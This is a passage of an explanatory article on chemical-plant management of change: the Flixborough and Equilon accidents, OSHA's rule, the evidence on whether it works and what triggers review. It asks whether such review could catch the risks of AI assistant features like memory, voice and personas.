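# Management of Change for AI Assistant Features: Would Process-Safety Review Catch the Risks of Memory, Voice and Personas?

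## What management of change requires, and what changes in an assistant

Management of change (MOC) is the procedure a chemical plant uses to review, authorize and record a change before making it. It applies to a rewritten operating instruction or a hose fitted for a weekend as well as to a new reactor or raw material. US law requires it at plants that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. It is part of process safety management, a wider set of duties meant to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases.

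Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also keep changing a product while people are using it. They have added memory of past conversations, spoken dialogue and adjustable personalities, all of which can create risks for users. Whether the plant procedure would catch those risks before launch depends first on what it requires, and most of its steps make sense only if you know about the accident that prompted it.

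### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, made caprolactam, the raw material for nylon 6. One section of the plant oxidized cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². On 27 March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor through a crack about six feet long. According to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official Court of Inquiry, managers met the next morning and decided to take the reactor out, bridge the gap with a pipe and restart on the other five. Nobody at the meeting saw the bridge as a design problem, and only one man seriously doubted that it was wise to restart before anyone had explained the crack or inspected the remaining reactors.

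The openings on either side of the gap were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between two expansion bellows, the flexible corrugated sleeves that let pipework expand as it heats. The engineers had checked that a straight 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and hold the pressure, but they did no calculations for the dog-leg.

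The calculation is short. Pressure pushes on each bellows with a thrust PA, the pressure times the cross-sectional area, which here was about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two thrusts lie on one line and balance. In the dog-leg they lay on parallel lines a distance 2e apart, which produced a turning moment of PA × 2e that only sideways forces at the bellows could resist. With the centres of the bellows 2L apart, each sideways force was F = PAe/L, or about 2.8 tonnes, on a part that should carry none. The bellows manufacturer's guide was clear that two bellows out of line need proper support, but nobody at Nypro consulted it or the relevant British Standard. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. One engineer sketched supports for the pipe, but nobody built them, and the pipe sat on scaffold poles.

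Before the restart, staff filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² to check for leaks, but they did not test its strength. The safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², and the British Standard called for a test above that pressure. The Court judged that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster. Experiments on a heated replica support this judgment, as its bellows twisted permanently out of shape at 9.8 kg/cm².

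The plant ran on the bypass for two months without trouble, then shut down for a repair to another part of the site. On Saturday 1 June, while operators were heating the plant back up, the bypass pipe gave way. The vapour cloud exploded at 4.53 in the afternoon with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, injured another 36 on the site and damaged about 1,800 houses. The Court cleared the operators. Pressure and temperature had risen higher than the pipe had been exposed to before, but no higher than careful staff might allow.

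The Court considered the plant well designed and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant, and that a competent person inspect and test a pressure system after any significant modification, before it goes back into use. It also drew a lesson about people, because the post of works engineer had been vacant since early in the year, which left no mechanical engineer on site with the standing to stop the job. A senior engineer from one of the owners was available by telephone, but nobody rang him. He told the Court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first.

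### From an accident to a rule

Trevor Kletz, safety adviser to the petrochemicals division of the British chemical company ICI, had reason to doubt the Court's view that such a combination of errors was very unlikely ever to recur. His staff newsletter *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?* (Kletz, 1976) described a series of similar accidents and near misses. On one tank, someone had closed off the six-inch vent and used a three-inch opening in its place. The smaller vent choked, compressed air burst the tank, and two men died. On another, engineers sent steam up a vent stack to disperse cold gas. The condensed water froze and blocked the stack, and the tank ruptured.

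Kletz argued that such accidents happened because nobody saw the hazard and "no-one asked the right questions", not because methods of prevention were unknown. The best evidence is a bypass that ICI installed in 1972, two years before Flixborough. Erosion had made a hole in a large vessel, and ICI replaced the vessel with a temporary pipe 36 inches wide with two bends in it, a harder job than Nypro's. The drawing office worked until ten at night to design the pipe and its supports, and engineers examined all the connected equipment that might also have eroded. The work took nine days, several more than at Flixborough. The engineering knowledge therefore existed, but nothing at Nypro obliged a hurried group of managers to go and find it.

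ICI's remedy had three parts. A competent manager and a competent engineer had to authorize every modification in writing, however cheap and however temporary; a checklist helped them look for consequences; and training was to persuade staff that the first two were worth the trouble. Others were moving the same way. Turney, in *Flixborough*, a review written forty years after the explosion, traces the first call for a formal system to the opening issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, published within months of it. That article wanted even minor modifications, and changes in operating procedures, to go through a HAZOP, a structured team study of what could go wrong. Turney believes that such a system, together with the Court's design standards, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. In fairness to Nypro, as CCPS's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005) notes, hardly anyone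 in the industry had a mature system in 1974. (CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, is a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.)

Turney's confidence is reasonable for the pipe, but it is harder to extend to two other changes at Flixborough that nobody thought of as modifications. The first was that staff sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute an earlier small leak. Nitrates in the water corroded the steel and caused the crack. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, asks whether even a formal review of the spraying would have spotted the danger, since it would have needed both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes. The second change was the works engineer's departure. Turney points out that a resignation happens to a company and would not necessarily trigger a review.

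Management of change became a legal requirement in the United States in 1992. Congress had told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator, to write a standard for chemical plants that included, at a minimum, written procedures for managing change. In explaining the standard, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) called management of change one of the most important parts of the programme because many of the incidents the agency had reviewed began with a change, and it gave Flixborough as an example.

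### What the rule says

The rule is paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, or OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It obliges an employer to write and follow procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facilities that affect a process under the rule. The one exemption is a "replacement in kind", a swap that meets the original design specification. Before any change, the procedures must make sure that someone has addressed five things:

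- The technical basis for the change, meaning the engineering reasons for expecting it to work. For the Flixborough bypass this would have included the missing calculation of the forces on the bellows.
- Its impact on safety and health.
- Any modifications to the operating procedures.
- The time period that the change needs. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a limit and watches it.
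- The authorization requirements, that is, who has to approve.

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed part of the process starts up. Some companies wanted this duty to cover only the people who operate the process. OSHA refused, reasoning that a maintenance worker or contractor who has not heard of a change may cause an accident by doing the job the old way. Finally, the employer must update the operating procedures and the process safety information, which includes the plant's diagrams, its safe operating limits and the basis of its design.

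One of Kletz's cases shows why keeping records is more than clerical work. For thirty years a factory had drawn the air for its breathing masks from the top of a compressed-air main. By the time workers renewed the main, everyone had forgotten why the branch was on top. They moved it to the bottom, where water collects, and a man working inside a vessel got a faceful of water.

Paragraph (l) does not specify a method of review, how senior the approver must be, or the level of risk at which the employer must refuse a change. Companies fill these gaps with their own procedures and with industry guidance.

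### One valve, from request to close-out

A small case in Kletz's newsletter shows how the steps fit together. A drain valve on a pipeline of liquefied petroleum gas leaked a cloud of vapour about five feet across. The leak was easy to stop, but investigators then found that the valve was brass, of a type the stores kept for central heating, and had the wrong pressure rating for the gas. The fitter had screwed it on, although the company no longer allowed screwed fittings on such lines, and the second valve or blanking plate that should have backed it up was missing. ICI had already spent £30,000 making the gas equipment at that plant safer. Neither the fitter, the supervisor nor anyone who used the branch had noticed anything wrong.

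Suppose a plant with MOC faces the same situation, with the proper steel valve out of stock and a brass one on the shelf. The supervisor who wants to fit the brass valve becomes the originator and files a request. Brass does not meet the design specification, so the exemption for replacements in kind does not apply. According to OSHA's guidance, a typical form has spaces for the purpose of the change, its technical basis, the safety considerations, the documents that will need revision, the duration if the change is temporary, and the approvals. Mundy would also expect a marked-up copy of the piping diagram.

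The request then goes to reviewers. *Introduction to Management of Change*, from AIChE's CCPS, describes them as qualified people, normally independent of the originator, who may propose extra measures to control the risk. The depth of review depends on the change. OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist and one authorized person where the impact is minor and well understood. For a complex design change, it suggests a formal hazard evaluation, with approvals from operations, maintenance and safety. Here a checklist would probably be enough if it covers pressure rating, type of fitting and the need for a second valve. The reviewers send the request back, amended to require a valve with the right rating and no screw thread, and another valve behind it.

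The fitter starts work only after final approval, which often rests with someone outside the review team who can still reject the change. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from the British safety regulator, calls for a competent, senior person to give this approval, and Mundy adds that the approver's rank should rise with the remaining risk.

The plant may also need a pre-startup safety review before gas returns to the line. OSHA requires one when a modification is significant enough to alter the process safety information. The second valve alters the piping diagram, so a cautious plant would do the review here. The review confirms that the installation matches the design, the procedures are ready and adequate, the MOC requirements have been met and the operators have been trained. Kletz wanted the people who had authorized a modification to go and look at it themselves,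 because he held that something that looks wrong usually is wrong.

The remaining step is close-out, in which staff correct the master drawings, add the new valve to the maintenance schedule and order spares. According to AIChE, the plant decides which of these jobs must come before start-up and which can wait, and tracks them all until they are finished. Mundy suggests that managers keep count of the permanent changes still open after six months and the temporary ones past their due date.

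### The parts of an assistant

MOC already covers some software. OSHA's guidance treats revisions to computer programs as changes to equipment, and the Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* includes changes to software, control systems and personnel. But an assistant is a chat product that a company builds from a language model and its instructions, memory, interface and safety filters, and a launch can change any of these parts.

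| Part | What it is | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model turns its input into a reply | Swapping in a newly trained model |
| Reward signals | Scores that, during training, make some kinds of reply more likely than others | Counting users' thumbs-up ratings more heavily |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message | Adding a line that asks for a warmer tone |
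| Memory store | Saved notes or past conversations, from which software feeds material into new ones | Saving details automatically instead of on request |
| Voice interface | The software that takes in speech and produces it | Letting users interrupt a spoken reply |
| Persona settings | Options for the assistant's name, tone and character | Offering a new "playful" style |
| Safety filters | Separate checks that block or flag messages and replies | Moving the threshold at which a filter blocks a reply |
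| Rollout settings | The rules for which users get which version, and when | Going from 1% of users to everyone |

Some of these parts are much easier to change than others. Training new weights can take weeks or months, but a system prompt is ordinary text, and an edit to it can reach every user the same day.

Assistant features also affect one another. The model processes stored memories and the system prompt in the same text before it replies, so a note from months ago can shift an answer much as an instruction would. For process plants, HSE similarly advises reviewers to consider all parts of the plant, because a change may have effects far from where it was made.

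Memory lets an assistant use information from a user's earlier conversations in later ones. Voice lets the user talk to the assistant and hear it answer. Persona customization lets the user, or a business that builds on the model, choose how the assistant presents itself. None of the three fits neatly into one row of the table. Memory needs a store, instructions about what to save, and perhaps a filter for sensitive details. Voice may require new weights if the model processes sound directly, or only speech software around a text model. A developer can create a persona with a paragraph in the system prompt or train it into the model.

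### The argument in five premises

The case for using MOC on assistants is an argument by analogy. Process plants and assistants are both complicated systems that their operators change while they are in service, so a procedure that protects the people around a plant might also protect the people who use an assistant. The argument needs five premises.

1. MOC works in plants. Plants that use it suffer fewer or less serious accidents from changes than they otherwise would.
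2. A launch would trigger it. In a plant the trigger is a departure from a written specification or from the safe operating limits, the stated range outside which a process counts as abnormal. Someone at an AI company would have to recognize a new feature, or a small edit to an old one, as a departure of that kind.
3. The review would foresee the hazard. People examining the feature before launch would identify the harm that later matters, and describe it precisely enough for a colleague to do something about it.
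4. The finding would bind. Faced with a serious hazard in the reviewers' report, whoever controls the launch would fix the feature, delay it or drop it.
5. The procedure can keep pace with releases. Reviewers could finish a real examination in the time that developers leave between one version and the next.

A hazard reaches users if the launch never prompts a review, reviewers miss the hazard, managers overrule the reviewers, or the company releases the feature before the review is finished. The safety record of chemical plants also matters because, unless management of change (MOC) has prevented accidents there, an AI company has no particular reason to choose it over another way of checking its work.

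## Has management of change made chemical plants safer?

Advocates of MOC often repeat that 80% of large accidents trace back to a failure in it. Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, took the figure from *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* (2013), by Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari, safety specialists at the Italian oil company Eni. Gambetti and colleagues credit it to an unnamed "study". The only item in their reference list devoted to MOC is a conference talk, Almowalad's *Management of Change* (2012), whose abstract opens with a much weaker claim, that accident reports point to ineffective MOC as a major factor in many catastrophes. The 80% figure may come from that talk, but neither paper gives a sample of accidents or a method of counting.

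A similar figure with a clearer origin covers management as a whole. According to official guidance on the Seveso II Directive, the European Union's law on major chemical accidents, failures of the management system contributed to more than 85% of reported accidents (quoted in Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006, *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*). MOC is one of a dozen or so parts of such a system, and studies that count MOC failures separately find much lower figures.

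### Counting accidents

Piong and colleagues, chemical engineers in Malaysia, collected records of more than 1,000 accidents from American, European, Japanese and German databases for 1990 to 2015, and kept the 630 that had some connection with process safety management. They sorted these by which part of process safety management had failed. Many accidents had several causes, so the 630 produced 1,633 attributions. MOC accounted for 149 of these, or 9.1%, and ranked sixth. Process hazard analysis and operating procedures ranked highest, with almost 18% each.

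The 9.1% is a share of attributions, although the paper presents it as a share of accidents. The 149 attributions to MOC mean that it failed in at most 149 of 630 accidents, or about 24%. The true share is lower if some accidents have more than one MOC attribution. Out of the full collection of more than 1,000 accidents, 149 is less than 15%.

Nekhwevha and Telukdarie (2022), in *Analysis of Key Contributors to Process Safety Incidents*, reviewed 63 case studies and ranked MOC fourth among the causes, at 14%. They too describe this as a share of incidents. But their five leading causes add up to 79%, which would be oddly low if most incidents had several causes, so the percentages are probably shares of attributions again.

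Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, recorded whether each of 1,000 major incidents involved a modification, regardless of how the modification had been reviewed. The share that did was 4% for 1940 to 1969, 13% for the 1970s, 8% for the 1980s, 9% for the 1990s and 11% for 2000 to 2005. The first and last periods contain fewer than half as many incidents as each decade in between, so their percentages are less reliable. Duguid was disappointed that the share showed no sign of falling, given the industry's interest in MOC. Over the same period, the share of incidents with a missing or unsatisfactory HAZOP fell from 60% to 27%.

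Many of the American figures come from the work of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot write rules or issue fines. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a consultancy's summary of a study of 68 CSB cases, places process changes in the second of three tiers of problems. Process changes therefore appeared in somewhere between 13% of the incidents, the figure for the rarest problem, and 64%, the figure for the most common. The incidents had five problems on average, and one had thirteen.

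At first sight, *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) seems the least favourable study for the view that MOC failures matter. It examined 79 incidents at American chemical manufacturers between 2010 and 2020, drawn from CSB reports and companies' private files. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, paid for the work. Nine of 18 possible factors made the final ranking, with design, preventive maintenance and safeguards at the top. MOC was absent from the ranking.

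The scoring explains some of that absence. Wang and colleagues listed the five most common factors for all the incidents, for the more severe ones, and for the most severe, and gave points only to factors on those lists. A factor that came sixth every time would score nothing, so MOC could have failed in a fair number of the 79 incidents without appearing in the ranking. The categories also overlap, so an analyst could reasonably file an unreviewed bypass pipe under "design" rather than MOC.

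How much depends on the person reading the records is clearest from a search of eMARS, the EU's database of major accidents. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, describes how the engineering firm ABB Consulting searched 891 reports covering 1979 to August 2017. The searchers tried a wide range of terms and read more than 100 entries individually. They found four that explicitly involved MOC:

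- In 2006, a plant leaked ethylene after someone fitted a strainer where a filter belonged.
- In 2009, condensate leaked from a valve after workers had put it back with badly tensioned bolts.
- In 2011, an electrician died and two other people suffered injuries in a detonation on an oxygen system, after many changes to the process.
- In 2012, diesel escaped from a disused length of pipe that the plant had left in place.

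Four in 891 is less than half of one percent. Laughland finds that hard to believe and blames the records, which are generally very poor. That seems right, since Piong and colleagues drew partly on the same database and attributed far more accidents to MOC failures. Specialists reading overlapping records can therefore reach estimates of how often MOC failed that differ by a large factor.

### What inspectors found missing

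Inspections provide evidence about MOC even where no accident has happened. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, OSHA ran a programme of refinery inspections from 2007 to 2011. According to OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009), refineries had suffered more fatal or catastrophic releases in fifteen years than any other sector under the process-safety rule, so the inspectors' findings may not hold for other plants.

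Laughland reports that OSHA issued about 1,000 citations under the rule. MOC ranked fifth, with 92 citations, or 9%. In 39 of the 92, the refinery had not established a procedure or was not using it. That is a high number for a duty that had been law for fifteen years when the inspections began. The average penalty for a violation was $6,859.

Chemical manufacturers show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues counted 3,020 citations under the same rule between 2010 and August 2020, and 224 of them, about 7%, concerned MOC, which again ranked fifth. Among the 136 citations from inspections that involved a death, MOC was not in the top five, although with so few citations, one or two accidents could change the order.

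OSHA cancelled its refinery programme in 2017, after merging it into a programme for all chemical facilities covered by the rule, according to a note on the *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2009).

The rule has drawn criticism for what it leaves out. After Texas City, the CSB recommended that OSHA require an MOC review for organizational changes, which paragraph (l) does not mention. In October 2017, the board's list of investigations relevant to modernizing the rule still included this recommendation. It also included a call to cover fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate, made after the 2013 explosion in West, Texas, which killed twelve volunteer firefighters and two members of the public. Some states have acted on their own. The CSB links California's stronger process-safety rules to the recommendations it made after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond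 refinery.

### Why the counts cannot measure prevention

These numbers don't show how many accidents MOC has prevented. To find that out, a researcher would need to know what share of reviewed changes lead to accidents and what share of unreviewed changes do. Accident records give at best the number of accidents in each group, so the researcher would also need the total number of changes in each.

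Suppose a group of plants makes 10,000 changes, and 100 of them lead to accidents. Investigators find that 60 of the 100 had no review and 40 did. Whether this is good evidence for reviewing changes depends on how many of the 10,000 the plants reviewed.

| Share of changes reviewed | Accidents per 1,000 reviewed changes | Accidents per 1,000 unreviewed changes | Apparent effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
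| 90% | 4.4 | 60 | Accidents about 14 times less likely |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | None |
| 20% | 20 | 7.5 | Accidents nearly three times more likely |

None of the accident studies reports this share. Gambetti and colleagues come closest, estimating that 50 to 100 of every 1,000 work orders involve changes that need MOC, and that 5 to 10 of those might be high-risk. They attribute these figures to another study, which they do not name. They also recommend that companies track how many undocumented changes they find for each change that goes through the MOC system, which is close to the missing figure. A company that published this ratio alongside its accident record would add more to the subject than another ranking of accident causes.

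Even then the comparison would be unfair, because plants should review their most dangerous changes most carefully. Reviewed changes could have the worse record even if every review had helped, just as hospital patients are sicker than people at home.

Investigators' methods also distort the evidence. MOC is a standard heading in their schemes for classifying causes, and any plant that has run for some years has made many changes. After an explosion, investigators can usually find one that looks relevant. Nobody searches as hard through the history of a plant that hasn't had an accident, so there is no way to tell whether poorly reviewed changes are more common at plants that have explosions.

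Many of the accidents also happened where MOC was not legally required. According to Primatech, only about 40% of the 68 CSB cases occurred in processes covered by OSHA's rule. The other 60% are hardly evidence that the requirement fails, although they may show what happens without it.

Finally, the share of accidents caused by changes can stay the same while their number falls. If 10 of 100 accidents come from changes and better management halves accidents of every kind, 5 of 50 will come from changes, which is still 10%. Duguid's flat percentages therefore don't prove that MOC failed, but they are evidence against the idea that MOC reduced accidents from changes much faster than the industry reduced other accidents.

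### Whether accidents fell after the rules came in

A better test would compare accident rates before and after the law required process safety management, or between plants that do it well and plants that do it badly. Either comparison would test all the duties together, and MOC is only one of them.

OSHA made a prediction that such data could check. In its cost-benefit analysis for the 1992 rule, it forecast that in the sixth to tenth years the rule would cut risk by 80%, avoiding 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year. (This 80% has nothing to do with the one about MOC failures.)

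Rosenthal and colleagues reviewed the evidence available by 2006 and found no significant fall in accidents. In the United States, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected under its own related rule showed no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries from 1995 to 1999. In Europe, an analysis of the official database found no significant reduction in the rate of major accidents over the previous 10 to 20 years, and no change in their average severity.

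The American figures do not allow a true before-and-after comparison, because they start three years after OSHA issued its rule. They also stop in the second year of the forecast period. A modest improvement could easily have escaped notice, but if the rule had been on course for an 80% reduction, some trace should have been visible by 1999.

Rosenthal and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either good management systems do not prevent accidents, contrary to what the industry believes, or the rules had not led companies to adopt good ones. They favoured the second and suspected that many companies, if not most, had no effective system in operation. This is a hypothesis, which they proposed to test with case-control studies comparing plants that had reported accidents with plants that had not.

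Comparisons between plants provide little evidence because process accidents are rare. The EPA's rule covered 15,430 facilities, which reported 1,970 accidents in five years, or about one per facility every 40 years. At that rate, a plant has a 78% chance of going a decade without a reportable accident. If a better safety system halved the risk, the chance would rise only to 88%, so ten years without an accident is very weak evidence that a plant's system works. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a single plant's system from its own record of such accidents.

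They contrast this with ordinary workplace injuries, of which the average facility had about three a year. At one company with more than 50 sites, a safety-management questionnaire predicted injuries well, with a correlation of −0.87 between the scores of 12 sites and their injury rates over three years. The results are weaker for process accidents. One study of six European chemical sites could not establish a robust link between its safety-management assessments and the sites' records of leaks and injuries. Another, of 13 offshore oil and gas companies, found most of the expected links in the first year, but in the second many of them disappeared and one ran opposite to the expected direction.

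A large enough study might show whether process safety management as a whole makes plants safer. By a standard sample-size calculation, detecting a halving of the accident rate would require following about 400 plants with a good system and 400 without for five years.

MOC alone is much harder to test. Suppose changes cause one accident in five and MOC prevents half of those. Total accidents would then fall by only a tenth, and the same study would need nearly 12,000 plants in each group, more than the EPA's rule covered in total. Counting only accidents that began with a change would cut this to about 1,900 plants per group, but would require records that reliably identify them. Laughland's search suggests that Europe, at least, has no such records. American researchers also could not easily find a comparison group, because OSHA's rule requires every plant it covers to have an MOC procedure.

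AI companies may be able to learn faster than chemical companies whether reviewing changes makes their products safer. A company that changes its assistant every week could log each change, whether anyone reviewed it, and what went wrong afterwards. For harms that are frequent and appear quickly, it might have an answer within months.

### What auditors find

Auditors can at least see how MOC operates from day to day. Laughland draws on ABB's audits of plants in several industries. Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, draws on nearly 25 years of visiting sites as an insurance engineer, most recently for Swiss Re. Neither gives rates, and the plants are not a random sample. Several of Laughland's clients asked for an audit because an insurer had raised concerns, and one because it had just had a serious incident. But the two accounts agree closely with each other and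 with the pitfalls Gambetti and colleagues list from their own experience.

Plants often lack a clear definition of what counts as a change. Laughland puts this first among the recurring faults, and Clarke has seen staff replace a pump with one of a different type without filling out a management of change form. Changes to staff and organization get less attention than changes to equipment, partly because companies leave them to the personnel department.

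People who review changes may not be trained to do it. ABB's auditors repeatedly found companies that had not defined what competence a reviewer needs, or that gave no guidance on when a change needs a full HAZOP. One British gas terminal needed a way to ensure that only trained people could approve a change.

Temporary changes often outlast their approval. Clarke's favourite example is a hose that staff call temporary but that has been in place for months. The usual limit is about 30 days, and Clarke would treat anything older than three months as permanent. One refinery in Laughland's audits had set no time limit.

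Reviews also pile up. Clarke has visited companies with hundreds or even thousands of open MOC files, many for changes nobody intended to make. In some, the cause was a well-meant rule that every change must have a HAZOP. The backlog then led people to slip small changes through with no scrutiny, when a checklist would have given them some.

Bypassing the procedure is the most damaging of these faults because it leaves no record. Workers told ABB's auditors that the system required too many signatures from too many departments, and that they just wanted to get the job done. Clarke writes that where the manager must sign a paper form in person, staff on night or weekend shifts may skip the procedure for fear of a reprimand when the manager returns. Gambetti and colleagues conclude that a modest system that people use regularly is much better than an elaborate one they sometimes ignore.

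Some parts of management of change are easy to improve. Laughland mentions a company that started counting its uncompleted MOCs and had cut the number from 120 to zero by 2007. But this count measures paperwork, and staff can close a file without thinking any harder about the hazard.

### The reply that nobody used it

Practitioners usually answer that MOC works and that accidents happen when people do not use it. Laughland reads the four European cases this way and urges managers to feel "chronic unease" about any change that escapes the system. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), a guide for European inspectors, similarly says that failing to identify a safety-relevant change is a primary cause of many accidents. It refers to numerous studies but does not name them.

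The reply is partly true. It fits the unreviewed bypass at Flixborough and 39 of the 92 refinery citations, which were for absent or unused procedures. But the other 53 were for other breaches of the MOC requirements. Among the European cases, the entry for the condensate leak lists an inadequate procedure as the cause and mentions no skipped review. The Joint Research Centre's list of common failures includes poor risk assessment and recommendations that nobody carried out, both of which can happen only after a review has begun. Piong and colleagues also name inadequate risk assessment among the main reasons MOC fails.

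Investigators could also define MOC so that it cannot fail. If they blame every accident after a skipped review on non-use, and every accident after a completed review on poor use, no accident could be evidence against the procedure. To test it fairly, they have to define in advance what counts as using it.

Researchers who want to know how well a drug works in practice usually count everyone who was prescribed it, including those who stopped taking it, because a drug that people will not take does little good. MOC should be judged the same way, since staff avoid it for reasons built into its design, such as the signatures and the delay. Busy staff at an AI company that adopts MOC will sometimes avoid it too, and nobody has measured what MOC achieves under those conditions. The better evidence for MOC comes from engineering cases such as ICI's 1972 bypass, where people looked for a known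 kind of fault before they restarted the plant.

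## Which changes trigger a review

People can review a change only if they recognize it as one, and what counts as a change under US law depends almost entirely on the law's one exception.

### Replacement in kind

OSHA defines a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". OSHA (1996) confirmed that any other modification must go through MOC, even one too small to need a pre-startup safety review.

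The exception keeps the system usable. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guideline, warns that a large site does so much maintenance that MOC would soon break down if every job went through it. The guideline sets exempt activities beside similar ones that need review, among them:

| Replacement in kind | Change that needs review |
|---|---|
| Raising the process temperature within specified limits | Cutting the cooling time below specified limits |
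| Fitting a valve identical in every respect | Fitting a valve without a rising stem where the procedure tells operators to open it a set number of turns |
| Sampling on Mondays and Thursdays instead of Tuesdays and Fridays | Sampling once a week instead of twice |
| Promoting a qualified operator to chief operator | Changing the qualifications for chief operator |
| Running the same control program on equivalent computer hardware | Switching an advanced control strategy on or off |
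| Returning equipment to service after a short, well-managed break | Returning it after a long break in which other parts of the unit changed |

Even if the new valve in the second row is as good as the old one, an operator who follows the procedure and counts turns may no longer know how far it is open.

Borderline cases tend to involve a new part that matches the old one in the property someone checked but differs in another. Olsen (2022), in *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications*, describes pressure transmitters that began to leak soon after technicians installed them on a high-pressure gas line. The old model was obsolete, and staff had assumed the new one was a replacement in kind because it measured the same range. But its body had a different pressure rating, and no instrument specialist had looked at the swap.

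ABS Group's *Change Identification Issue*, an entry in the consultancy's catalogue of accident causes, describes a maintenance department that fitted a stiffer gasket in a line carrying sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. Nobody reviewed the change because the gasket would last longer and the site's procedure exempted "similar or better" materials. The gasket did not seal at the old torque settings, and gas escaped. In another ABS Group example, a purchasing department switched to a cheaper supplier of a raw material, which arrived at twice the concentration and ruined a batch of product. The MOC system did not flag the switch because the material's name was the same.

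Sometimes the new part works and the hazard lies in what staff add to make it fit. The conference paper *When Is a RIK Not a RIK?* (2009) describes a control valve that a plant replaced during a shutdown and classed as a replacement in kind. The new valve had a built-in transducer, so staff had to splice in ten more feet of instrument wire to connect it. The plant later had a serious leak, although the work had never opened the pipes or vessels that held the chemicals. Investigators found water in the conduit around the splice, most likely from the first significant rain since the shutdown.

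Regulators can close some of these gaps by choosing a strict specification. Under Pennsylvania's guidance for water systems, a pump that can deliver 50 gallons a minute is not an in-kind replacement for a 30-gallon-a-minute pump, even if the operator sets it to 30. The comparison is based on what the equipment can do, presumably because a setting is easy to change.

AXA XL Risk Consulting points out that the exemption lets staff skip the review, but somebody has to review the job to know that it is exempt. The guideline's solution is a list of swaps the site has already checked, so that staff can compare new ones with it. This helps with routine work, but a manufacturer may change a gasket material or a pressure rating without telling anyone. Olsen would ask a specialist in the relevant discipline whether a change is exempt, because the answer will not take long if the question really is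 simple. Asking a specialist would have caught the transmitter change and probably the gasket change.

Staff changes are harder to fit into a definition about replacing parts. According to a 2009 OSHA memorandum cited by the law firm Fisher Phillips, mergers, staffing changes and budget revisions trigger MOC if they affect process safety at the plant. Under that interpretation, the works engineer's departure from Nypro would have needed a review. The firm's writer suspects that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read the memo.

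### The Equilon fire

On 25 November 1998, six people died at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, after staff improvised a way of doing an unusual job. They had replaced no equipment and added only a steam hose. The account below comes from the Chemical Safety Board's 2001 bulletin *Management of Change*.

The fire happened in a delayed coker, a unit that converts heavy, tar-like oil to lighter fuels and leaves behind coke, a coal-like solid. Hot oil fills a drum several storeys high. Operators then divert the flow to an empty drum and cool the full one, first with steam and then with water. The steam opens passages in the tar for the water to flow through. Once the mass is cool and solid, workers open both ends of the drum and cut the coke out.

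A storm on 24 November cut the refinery's power. One drum had been filling for about an hour and was about 7% full. The power returned after two hours, but the refinery had no steam for another ten. In that time, the oil in the pipe to the drum began to solidify. When operators tried to inject steam by the normal route, the route was plugged.

The refinery had been in the same position in 1996. After an interruption, staff cooled a partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke came out. An internal team recommended written procedures for such drums, but nobody completed them. The supervisor on duty in 1998 knew how serious the earlier incident had been and told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand.

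In the morning he met the operators to decide how to empty it. No engineer was present. The exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (about 430°C) for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, but the supervisor was wary because of what had happened in 1996. They agreed to inject some steam through a hose and then open the drum. As precautions, they kept the number of people to a minimum and required the workers who removed the bolts to wear breathing apparatus, in case the weak flow of steam had left toxic compounds in the tar.

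They had prepared for the wrong hazard. Only the material next to the walls had cooled. In the insulated core, the remaining heat was still breaking down the oil and had created a pocket of hot, pressurized vapour. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum would take weeks to cool if left to stand. When the operator lowered the bottom cover, the vapour rushed out and caught fire. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

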